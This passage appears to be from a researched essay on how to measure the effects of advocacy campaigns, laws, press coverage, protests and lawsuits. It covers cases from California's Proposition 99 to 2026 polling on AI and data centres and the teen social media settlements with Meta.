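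Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2014 that each barrel of oil left in the ground would cut world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. On that estimate, leaving Keystone XL's 830,000 barrels a day in the ground would have cut world consumption by about 500,000 barrels a day, or half a percent. In its review that year, the State Department expected almost no effect because it assumed the oil would travel by rail or through other pipelines.

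Events have mostly supported the State Department. American imports of Canadian crude roughly doubled between 2010 and 2024, to about four million barrels a day, as companies enlarged other pipelines. But in late 2018 the shortage of pipelines made Canadian oil so cheap that Alberta ordered its producers to cut output by 325,000 barrels a day, and it kept limits in place for almost two years.

New York's fracking ban protected the state's land and water, as most of its supporters wanted, but it did little to reduce gas use. Over the following decade, Pennsylvania's gas output rose by more than two-thirds, and New Yorkers kept burning about as much gas as before, much of it from across the state line.

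Coal is the exception. American power plants and factories burned about 700 million tons less of it in 2024 than in 2008, while exports rose by less than 30 million tons, so exports account for very little of the drop. Gas replaced much of the coal-fired electricity. It emits about half as much carbon dioxide when burned, though methane leaks reduce the benefit. The fall in coal use has also proved partly reversible. In May 2025 the federal government ordered a Michigan coal plant to keep running days before its owner was due to close it.

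## Statistical studies of campaigns, press coverage and lawsuits

The Sierra Club fought coal plants in the same years that gas became cheap, and a history of the campaign, however detailed, cannot separate the effects of the two. Most case histories have this problem. They can show that a campaign came first and that executives worried about it, but not what would have happened without it. Campaigners also choose their targets, and if they pick companies that are already in trouble, those companies will probably do badly afterwards whether or not the campaign has any effect.

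Statistical studies estimate what would have happened without a campaign, law or news story by comparing the places or companies it reached with others it did not. They assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but can't prove that they would have continued to.

### California's Proposition 99

One of the best-known studies of this kind estimated that Proposition 99 had cut California's cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person by 2000. In November 1988, 58 percent of California's voters approved the measure, although the tobacco companies heavily outspent its supporters. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and set the money aside for health and anti-smoking programmes. At first, more than 100 million dollars a year went to anti-smoking projects. The measure also encouraged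 towns to restrict smoking. None had previously required restaurants to be completely smoke-free, but about 140 such laws passed between 1989 and 2000.

Yearly cigarette sales in California fell from 90 packs per person in 1988 to about 42 in 2000. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, since sales had been declining since the late 1970s. The rest of the country makes a poor comparison, because in 1988 people there bought about 27 percent more cigarettes and their sales had been falling more slowly. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), therefore built an artificial comparison state, called a synthetic control.

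They first dropped the states that had started large tobacco programmes of their own or raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more by 2000. That left 38. A computer then looked for the mixture of these states that came closest to California before 1989 in cigarette prices, income, beer drinking, the share of people aged 15 to 24, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The weights had to add up to one and none could be negative, so the mixture stayed within the range of real states. The best match was:

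synthetic California = 0.334 × Utah + 0.234 × Nevada + 0.199 × Montana + 0.164 × Colorado + 0.069 × Connecticut

The other 33 states were given no weight. The mixture as a whole only had to behave like California before the measure passed, so it could include Utah, which seems an odd stand-in because many people there are Mormons and don't smoke. The mixture's sales had been close to California's since 1970, and in 1988 they were 91.6 packs per person, compared with 90.1 in California and an average of 114.2 in the 38 states.

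For each later year, the estimated effect is California's sales minus those of the mixture. The gap grew to about 26 packs by 2000. From 1989 on, it averaged almost 20 packs a year, a reduction of about 25 percent. By this estimate, Proposition 99 caused a little more than half of the fall in sales after 1988.

A gap could also open by chance. To see how often that happens, Abadie and colleagues pretended that each of the 38 other states had passed the measure instead, built a synthetic version of that state and measured its gap. They call this a placebo test, because nothing had really happened in those states in 1989. Some states were hard to match even in earlier years. New Hampshire, for example, had the highest sales of all, so no average of other states could reproduce it, and a large gap there after 1988 means little. They therefore compared each state's gap with how badly the match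 had fitted beforehand:

ratio = average squared gap after 1988 ÷ average squared gap up to 1988

California's ratio was about 130, the highest of any state. If the measure had had no effect and every state were equally likely to rank first, the chance of California ranking first would have been 1 in 39, or 2.6 percent.

Nevada makes up almost a quarter of the mixture and borders California. If Californians bought cigarettes there to avoid the tax, Nevada's sales would have risen and made the measure look more effective than it was. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) addresses this problem by allowing the measure to affect sales in neighbouring states too. The bias is probably small, since even four extra packs per Nevadan would add only about one pack to the gap. Smuggling is harder to rule out, because the sales figures come from tax records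 and miss untaxed cigarettes.

Statisticians often test new methods on the California data, so the result has been checked more than most. *Synthetic Control* (2026) reproduced it almost exactly, *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) found a reduction with every method it compared, and *An alternative to synthetic control for models with many covariates under sparsity* (2020) estimated a long-run effect of about 30 packs. Other statisticians think the original figure may be too high. *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017) raised this possibility after running its own placebo tests. *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) examined one way it could happen. A state may match California's low sales partly because of a temporary dip, and when its sales recover, the gap widens even if nothing has changed in California.

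The most serious challenge comes from a newer method, introduced in 2021 by Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues, that compares changes in sales rather than levels and gives some earlier years more weight than others. They estimated an average reduction of about 16 packs a year, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. The margin is wide because so little of the data covers California after the measure took effect. Mendez, in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata*, a tutorial on the method, counts 1,209 yearly observations, only 12 of them from California after 1988. The evidence still best supports a substantial reduction, but the estimate of 26 packs is imprecise.

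The estimate also covers a package of measures. The tax added roughly a fifth to the price of a pack, about as much as the 1998 settlement did later, so the tax alone explains a drop of about 8 percent, or a third of the total. Advertising and smoke-free laws may account for much of the rest. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz found that the measure sped up the decline in sales by 2.7 packs a year until 1992, but by only 0.7 packs a year from 1993 to 1997, after the state cut the programme's budget.

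### Films, magazines and newspapers

A law's effect on behaviour is easier to show than a film's or a news story's, because a law starts on a known date and applies to everyone in the state. *No Fracking Way* (Vasi and colleagues, 2015) tried to show that the anti-fracking documentary *Gasland* had an effect, using the dates and places of local screenings. The study followed all 3,322 cities and towns in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia day by day from July 2010 to May 2013, recording when each held an anti-fracking event or banned fracking.

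In the two months after a screening within five miles, a town's rate of anti-fracking events was about 45 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Over four months the increase was about 19 percent, so the effect faded quickly. Towns were more likely to pass a ban if they held more of these events, if nearby places already had a ban, or if they had many nonprofit organisations of any kind. The number of environmental groups made no difference. This fits Doug McAdam's view that people need an existing group through which to act, though it need not be devoted to the cause.

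Activists arranged many of the screenings, probably in towns that were ready to protest anyway. Vasi and colleagues partly dealt with this by matching towns that had screenings with similar towns that did not, and they still found more protest in the screening towns over the following two months. Their evidence that the film led to bans through protest is weaker. They rely on the link between screenings and bans losing statistical significance once they took protests into account. But the coefficient only fell from 0.63 to 0.51, which is too small a change to establish that explanation given a margin of error of about 0.5 in either direction.

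#### Newspapers and pollution

Few newspapers report on factories' emissions. The economist Pamela Campa looked at the 20 plants in each US state with the largest toxic releases in the Toxics Release Inventory. Only 4 percent of them received any coverage in the local papers she searched, according to Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*.

Campa's *Press and Leaks* (2012), an early version of her study, compared emissions from 25,523 plants with many or few newspapers nearby from 1998 to 2009. Having four newspapers eight kilometres from a plant, rather than one, was associated with 9 percent lower emissions. She found this only in industries that sell to consumers, which suggests that companies feared losing customers. Places with many newspapers may also have better-informed residents, who would put pressure on a factory even without press coverage.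 To test this, Campa counted universities instead of newspapers, since they tend to be in the same kinds of places, and found no link with emissions.

Her published results also show that plants producing consumer goods that actually made the news cut their emissions by 29 percent compared with plants that newspapers ignored. One of the plants in the news was a power plant in Somerset, Massachusetts, that released almost a million pounds of toxic substances in 2000. In 2002 a local paper named it the third-biggest emitter in the state, and the next figures showed about 400,000 pounds. Reporters are most likely to notice a plant after an unusually bad year, and its emissions would probably fall the next year even without coverage. Campa found that the covered plants had followed the same trend as others before the articles appeared, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule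 it out. An embarrassing article could also lead a company to revise its emissions estimate rather than change the factory.

#### When a newspaper closes

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town* (2022), studied corporate misconduct after 33 daily papers closed between 2003 and 2015. The closures affected 1,357 workplaces in 49 counties. The study used a database of federal penalties for offences such as unsafe working conditions, pollution and fraud. It compared the change in penalties at each workplace after its local paper closed with the change over the same years at workplaces in the same state whose papers survived, a method called difference-in-differences. In the three years after a closure, penalties rose by 15.2 percent and the number of violations by 1.1 percent relative to the comparison workplaces. Releases of toxic chemicals also increased.

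Economic decline might both close a town's newspaper and lower its safety standards. To separate the effect of closures from that of decline, Heese and colleagues used the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, as a natural experiment. Craigslist reached different American cities in different years and took away income that newspapers depended on. This made closures more likely but gave factories no reason to break the law. Workplaces also committed more violations after closures that Craigslist helped to cause. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one paper, which is what one would expect if the paper had been monitoring local workplaces.

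The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Most workplaces have no penalty in most years, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one dollar to every figure before taking logarithms. Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth have since shown that percentages calculated this way can change if the penalties are measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The database includes only the offences that regulators caught. If a newspaper used to alert them to offences, its closure would hide some violations, and the true increase would be larger.

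Local newspapers do not always scrutinise local companies. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales found that the local press was reluctant to criticise DuPont over PFOA because the company was an important advertiser and employer. This helps to explain why it took a lawyer to expose the contamination near Parkersburg.

Press coverage can also influence legislators. Alexander Dyck, David Moss and Zingales studied the "muckraking" magazines of the early twentieth century, such as *McClure's*, which investigated oil, meatpacking and other industries. They concluded that exposés changed how members of Congress voted on the subjects the magazines covered. Mancur Olson had argued that learning about a policy takes a voter more effort than it is worth. Their explanation is that the magazines printed investigations alongside fiction and entertainment, so readers learned about an industry without setting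 out to. However, subscriptions were not randomly assigned, and people who bought reforming magazines may have lived mostly in places that were already turning towards reform, which could also explain the votes.

### How investors react

Share prices offer a quicker measure of harm to a company. An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved a share beyond what the stock market as a whole would explain:

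abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from returns in the months before the news. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, so the share has usually risen by 1.2 percent when the market rose by 1 percent. If the market rises by 1 percent on the day of a lawsuit and the share falls by 0.5 percent, its abnormal return is −1.7 percent. Adding up the abnormal returns for several days gives the effect over a longer period.

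*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) applied this method to June 1989, when the EPA first published Toxics Release Inventory figures. Reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of publication. Because the news about all of them came out at once, anything else that hurt industrial shares that day would look like an effect of disclosure. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. The falls may therefore have led companies to cut emissions, although very high emitters also had the most room to do so.

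It is less clear whether disclosure caused the wider fall in toxic releases, since ordinary pollution rules were changing too. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005) questioned the common belief that it did, and used differences between states to study how oil refineries had responded. But publication clearly gave people new information. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that house prices in the affected areas fell by 2 to 3 percent after the government added power plants and several other industries to the inventory in 1998, although the plants had been polluting before they had to report it.

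#### Protests

The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied share prices around 342 protests, reported in the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990, against listed companies. From 20 days before each protest to five days after, the companies' shares fell an average of 1.03 percent more than market movements would predict. In the two-day window around the protest itself, the extra fall averaged 0.27 percent.

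Protests about workers or consumers had the largest effects, and longer newspaper articles were associated with larger falls. The researchers were surprised to find that the number of protesters, the number of organisations and the presence of a boycott made no significant difference. They suggest that investors treat a protest as information about whether customers or staff are unhappy, so a small, well-reported protest may be as informative as a large one.

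The 1 percent figure looks less reliable after King and Soule's own check. When they removed cases in which something else important happened to the company at the same time, such as layoffs or a lawsuit, the average fall over the long window shrank from 1.03 to 0.40 percent. Most of that window comes before the protest. Investors may have heard that a protest was coming, but protesters may also have chosen companies that were already doing badly that month. The study includes only protests reported in the *New York Times*, so it leaves out the many that were known only locally.

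#### Lawsuits

Climate suits move share prices by similar amounts. *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Grantham Research Institute in London, examined 108 suits filed between 2005 and 2021 against companies listed in the United States and Europe. A new suit or an unfavourable ruling lowered returns by an average of 0.41 percent. A summary for policymakers with the same title gives "around 1%", which overstates the average in the published article. For the largest fossil fuel producers and similar companies, the fall was 0.57 percent after a filing and 1.50 percent after an unfavourable decision. Suits that made a new legal argument, or were the first of their kind in a country, had larger effects than familiar ones.

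For a company worth 400 billion dollars, 0.57 percent is more than 2 billion, a large sum compared with the cost of filing a suit. But a change in the oil price can move an oil company's share price that much in a day, so its managers may hardly notice. The 2023 working paper found no statistically significant effect of new suits against companies outside the group of very large emitters. It also doesn't cover what companies did next, so it can't show whether a fall in the share price persuaded managers to emit less or only to hire more lawyers.

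Investors may care much more about a company's expected legal costs than about its reputation. According to a summary by the investment company Mirova, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000. The first press report of an allegation cut the company's share value by an average of 1.69 percent over two days. In the cases with known penalties, however, fines and clean-up costs averaged 2.26 percent of the company's value, while its shares had lost only 0.62 percent. If bad publicity had driven away many customers, the fall in share value should have exceeded the fines and clean-up costs. On this evidence, shareholders will not worry much about a campaign that damages a polluter's reputation without creating a legal cost.

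Event studies can understate or overstate lasting harm. They detect only surprises, so if investors expected a suit months before, its filing will barely move the share price even if the suit is costly. A window of a few days also can't show whether the price recovered a month later. Researchers seldom use longer windows because other news soon obscures the effect.

### Energy projects that met resistance

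Counting how many disputed projects went ahead is a direct way to measure the effect of opposition. In 2020, Leah Temper and colleagues examined 649 disputes over energy projects around the world and found that more than a quarter of the projects had been cancelled, suspended or delayed. Wind farms, hydroelectric dams and other low-carbon projects provoked as much conflict as fossil fuel projects, so opposition to energy projects does not always help the climate.

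A quarter is a high share if the protests caused those outcomes, but the study has no comparison group of projects that nobody opposed. Many energy projects fail because the money runs out or prices change, and opponents may succeed more often against projects with weak finances. The figure also includes both year-long delays and permanent cancellations. The cases come mainly from an atlas to which researchers and activists contribute, so quiet disputes that ended in early defeat are probably missing. McAdam's sample of proposed projects, which avoided that problem, contained far less resistance.

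### Comparing the effects

| Event | Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 99 | Cigarette sales per person | About −25%, average over 12 years |
| News coverage of a plant making consumer goods | Reported toxic emissions | −29% |
| Closure of a local newspaper | Penalties at nearby workplaces | +15% over three years |
| *Gasland* screening | Rate of local anti-fracking events | About +45% for two months |
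| Protest in the *New York Times* | Share price | −0.4% to −1.0% over 26 days |
| Climate suit or unfavourable ruling | Share price | −0.4% |
| First report of an environmental violation | Share price | −1.7% over two days |

The percentages have different bases, so the table is only a rough guide. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over decades, and even a costly rule might lower it by only a few percent. The behavioural results still matter more for people who want to constrain an industry. California's measure changed how many cigarettes people bought, year after year, while most share-price studies cover only the period before anyone at the company has made a decision.

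Local rules and taxes have large effects partly because they apply to every shop, restaurant or well in the area, including those whose owners don't care about their reputation. But the 25 percent for Proposition 99 is the effect of a campaign that had already won its vote. Before the vote, its supporters could only have hoped for

expected effect = chance of winning × effect of the measure

A campaign with a one in ten chance of passing the same measure would reduce sales by 2.5 percent on average, plus any reduction from publicity alone. None of these studies estimates a campaign's chance of passing a measure.

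## Surveys and experiments on public support

A campaign is more likely to pass a measure that many people already support. By late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and an even larger share opposed having a data centre near their homes. But few of them chose a candidate because of these views. Campaigns against tobacco and fossil fuels had faced a similar problem.

### Opinion on AI and its regulation

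Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought it was too fast, 8 percent too slow, and about a quarter about right, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, 63 percent, although Pew let people answer that they were not sure, and 16 percent did. In AP-NORC's poll, majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too quickly, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying so. YouGov (2026) found a narrower gap around the start of June, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans.

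Support for regulation is higher still. From 24 to 27 September, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults about independent safety standards for AI companies, and 86 percent supported them even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. The question about standards tests support better than most because it mentions a drawback. But slower AI development is easy to accept, since few people would notice it as they would a higher electricity bill.

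Many of the same people doubt that anyone in government would regulate AI well. Labow reports that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, a larger share than trusted either one. In an early 2026 poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government to regulate AI properly. Voters who want an industry restrained but expect the government to do it badly may not fight hard for a bill.

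### Opposition to a data centre nearby

In March 2026, Gallup (2026) asked people whether they would favour or oppose the construction of an AI data centre in their area. Seventy-one percent were opposed, 48 percent strongly, and 27 percent were in favour. Among Republicans, 63 percent were opposed. Gallup's question had no middle answer. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published in September, describes a survey of 1,000 people that included one. In that survey, 65 percent opposed a local data centre, 11 percent supported one, and about a quarter chose the middle answer. Most of those who chose it seem to be people who would otherwise have been in favour.

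Opinion on data centres has also moved fast. TechRadar (2026) reports that 75 percent of 2,045 registered voters opposed a local data centre in an August poll for Heatmap Pro, and that strong support had fallen from 13 percent to 4 percent in a year. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* summarises an earlier Politico poll that found 37 percent in favour and 28 percent against. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain some of the change, but they are unlikely to explain all of a rise in opposition of more than 40 points.

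More people oppose a data centre nearby than oppose data centres in general. Of the 3,915 likely voters in the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), conducted from 27 to 30 October, 52 percent thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26 percent thought they were good. In the other polls, the share opposing one in their own community was 13 to 23 points higher than that 52 percent. So some local opponents would be content if the company built somewhere else, and a campaign for a national limit can't count on their support.

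### How many votes AI decided

Salience is how much weight voters give an issue when they vote, regardless of which side they take. Estimates for the November 2026 midterms range from 1 percent to more than half. The lowest is from the Republican pollster Cygnal. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the figure at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reports the NBC and exit-poll results. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports the Navigator figure, and EconoTimes reports the other two.

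| Question | Pollster and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What drove your vote? (AI) | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |
| Most important issue facing the country? (AI data centres) | NBC News, October | 3% |
| Which issues should be policy priorities? (AI) | Navigator, September | 16% |
| How important to your vote? (data-centre construction "extremely important") | Gallup, 1–19 October | 30% |
| Among the most important issues in your vote? (AI) | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 35% |
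| How big a factor in your vote? (data centres "crucial" or "major") | Exit polls, 3 November | Over 50% |

The figures are lowest when voters had to choose one issue over the others and highest when they could call every issue important. In AP-NORC's October poll of 1,119 adults, for example, 85 percent counted the economy among the most important issues, 84 percent the cost of living and 69 percent health care. AI comes well behind the economy on both types of question. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the single most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues.

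Politicians care mainly about the voters who would change sides. If 3 percent of voters call data centres their top issue, and a fifth of those would switch parties over them, then 0.6 percent of all votes change sides and the gap between the candidates moves by 1.2 points, which is enough to decide only very close races. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

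*Reason*, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, argues that the 3 percent understates their importance. Voters worry mainly that data centres will raise electricity prices, so some who told pollsters they were voting on the cost of living may have had data centres in mind. But the magazine also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Its explanation is that Republican candidates had turned against data centres too. If that is right, the issue decided few votes because opponents had already won over both candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centres.

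A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without weighing it against others. On the day that AI ranked last among the issues Cygnal asked about, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills. Tobacco's opponents also used a ballot measure, California's Proposition 99, and Alastair Mactaggart used one for his privacy law. The places that voted on data centres probably had many objectors already, so the results overstate opposition in an average town.

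### Majorities that waited for a law

Large majorities have supported action against other industries for years without getting it. In surveys for the US government, 52 percent of adults in 1964 and 70 percent in 1975 agreed that smoking should be allowed in fewer places. Yet no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law by the end of 2001.

The industry's lobbying caused part of the delay, but people who wanted smoking in fewer places did not necessarily want the laws that states eventually passed. Gallup found that only 17 percent of Americans wanted a total ban on smoking in restaurants in 1987, when most preferred separate sections. Support for a total ban reached 54 percent in 2005, when several states already had one. On this law, legislators roughly matched public opinion. The 86 percent who support independent safety standards for AI may likewise disagree once a bill specifies who does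 the testing and what happens to a model that fails.

Climate policy fits the pattern better. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have asked Americans since 2008 whether they support regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. About 80 percent did in November 2008, and about three-quarters still did in 2024. Congress has never set a national limit on carbon dioxide emissions. In 2009 the House passed a bill to set one, but the Senate dropped it the next year. The low priority people gave the issue helps to explain this. In January 2009 Pew asked people which of 20 issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Global warming came last, chosen by 30 percent.

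In salience, AI resembles climate change in 2009 more than it resembles second-hand smoke, which annoyed people every working day. But Boudreau reports that the share of Americans who named AI as a policy priority more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026.

### How protest tactics affect support

Protest can draw more attention to an issue, but it can also put people off. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested this in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), which reports six experiments on Americans, most of them recruited online. Each experiment randomly assigned people to learn about a milder or a more extreme protest, then measured their support for the movement. In one, some participants read that an animal rights group had marched peacefully, and others read that it had broken into a laboratory to free the animals. Other experiments covered protests against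 abortion or Donald Trump.

In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme, meaning harmful or highly disruptive. In five of the six, they also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their earlier politics. Participants tended to see the extreme protests as immoral and so identified less with the protesters. This leaves activists with a dilemma, because blocking a road also attracts reporters and puts pressure on officials, which a quiet march may not do.

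A movement with several groups may partly escape this dilemma. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied the "radical flank effect", or how a movement's most extreme group affects support for its moderates. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with a total of 2,772 people. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the researchers varied how radical the other group's tactics and demands were. The moderate group won more support when the other group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

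These results, published in 2022, are compatible with the earlier ones. Extreme tactics reduce support for the group that uses them, and may reduce support for the cause, while a separate group with its own name gains support. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, but support for climate policies did not noticeably change. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so its evidence is weaker than that from the experiments.

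AI campaigners include both moderate and radical groups. PauseAI keeps to lawful protest, while members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. If the radical flank effect carries over to AI, PauseAI would gain public support from Stop AI's blockades even if it disapproved of them. But none of these experiments was about AI, and people may react differently to a movement whose general aim most of them already share.

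### Warnings about extinction and about electricity bills

People who worry about AI disagree over which dangers to emphasise. Some researchers and campaigners argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. The journal *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, committing to the methods and analysis in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

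This is good evidence that readers can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time. It does less to answer critics who fear that legislators and journalists, who have limited time, will neglect present harms. For example, a committee that uses its hearings to discuss extinction has less time to discuss discrimination.

Local costs may persuade more people than either kind of warning. When Politico's pollsters told respondents that a data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bills, support for building one nearby fell from 37 percent to 23 percent, and at $50 a month it fell to 12 percent. Respondents had to take the increase as given, but in a real dispute the company would deny it.

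### When the industry answers

Most of these experiments measured people's opinions minutes after they read a single message, with no opposing argument. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing arguments of similar strength largely cancelled each other out when people heard both. An industry can also repeat its arguments for months.

Washington State's 2018 vote on a carbon fee shows how far opinion can shift during a campaign. A poll that October found 50 percent of voters in favour and 36 percent against. Opponents, funded mainly by oil companies, spent more than $30 million, and 57 percent voted no. The advertisements can't explain the whole shift, because ballot measures often lose support as the vote approaches and people look harder at the costs.

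AI companies had less success in 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. AI companies may do better by making concessions. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes an October poll in which support for statewide moratoria softened if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. A company that keeps such a promise accepts a payment as a constraint but can still build its data centre.

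## Lawsuits against social media and AI companies

Lawsuits over social media are the closest test of whether the methods used against tobacco work on software. Every pack of a cigarette brand is the same, and scientists can study what its smoke does to a lung, whereas an app shows each user something different and its maker can change it overnight. Most of what an app delivers is also speech, which American law protects. By late 2026 the social media lawsuits had won billions of dollars and changes to Instagram, and lawyers were bringing similar ones against the makers of chatbots.

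### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook. Courts have read the law broadly. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send about 1,100 men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick sued Grindr for selling a defective product with no means of stopping such abuse. A federal appeals court rejected his product-defect claim in 2019 because the harm still came from another user's posts.

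A similar argument succeeded in 2021 against Snap, whose app let users stamp their speed on a photo. Three young men died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened this filter. An appeals court let parents sue because Snap had made the filter itself and the filter could encourage speeding even if nobody posted a picture.

Families and school districts then sued the large platforms over features that they said kept teenagers scrolling. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, California, who handles many of these cases, ruled on the features separately. She let the plaintiffs sue over weak parental controls and age checks. But she ruled that Section 230 barred claims that the platforms should have limited teenagers' time by default, locked them out at night or made the feed stop at some point.

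Design and content are hard to separate. The companies' defenders argue that nobody would stay up watching an endless feed of dull videos, so the design does harm only through the content. Plaintiffs answer that the company alone decides whether the feed stops at midnight, regardless of what it shows.

### Two verdicts and a settlement

In March 2026 two juries found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, within two days. New Mexico had sued the company in 2023, after state investigators posed as children online and adults sent them sexual messages. The jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its apps were for children and set penalties of $375 million. State law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, so the state did not have to prove that Instagram had harmed any particular child.

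The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case was a 20-year-old woman who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her 6 million dollars, 70 percent of it from Meta. Under California law, she only had to show that the product was a substantial factor in causing the harm, so jurors could accept Meta's argument that she had other troubles and still find for her. Meta's share of the award equals about eleven minutes of its revenue. But this was a bellwether trial, a test case for similar lawsuits, and a thousand verdicts of the same size would cost the companies 6 billion dollars.

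A third trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as test cases for a much larger group of states. The privacy group EPIC reports that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, obtained through discovery, and that New Mexico had won a judgment of nearly $1 billion earlier that month. Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

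Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and guaranteed the states 12 billion dollars. It will pay about 5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18:

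- Daily use stops after two hours, and the apps lock between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit.
- If the rivals accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the lock runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- Notifications stop at night and during the school day.
- Meta hides the number of likes, bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offers a feed that no algorithm has tailored to the user.

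An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, according to Fortune (2026). The auditor can see Meta's internal data and documents and can report concerns to the attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but does not have to follow the auditor's own recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see them.

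Keller (2026) writes in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that she has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a "bounty" to impose rules on its competitors. The Master Settlement Agreement with the cigarette makers comes close, since it also gave states a financial reason to protect the settling companies from rivals with fewer obligations.

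TikTok went further in September. It settled with Alabama for $116.2 million and will pay the state another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in other states settling, even though Keller finds TikTok's promised product changes weaker than Meta's.

Three states stayed out of the main Meta deal. Texas negotiated its own for more than 1 billion dollars, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida is still suing and accused the others of settling for "peanuts". New Mexico has also won a 25 billion dollar judgment against Meta in a data privacy case, Keller reports. That is more than Meta promised all the other states combined, although a judgment is worth less than a settlement until the appeals are over.

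### How the Meta deal compares with the tobacco settlement

| | Cigarette makers, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to states | $206 billion over 25 years, with no end date | $12 billion to $17 billion over ten years |
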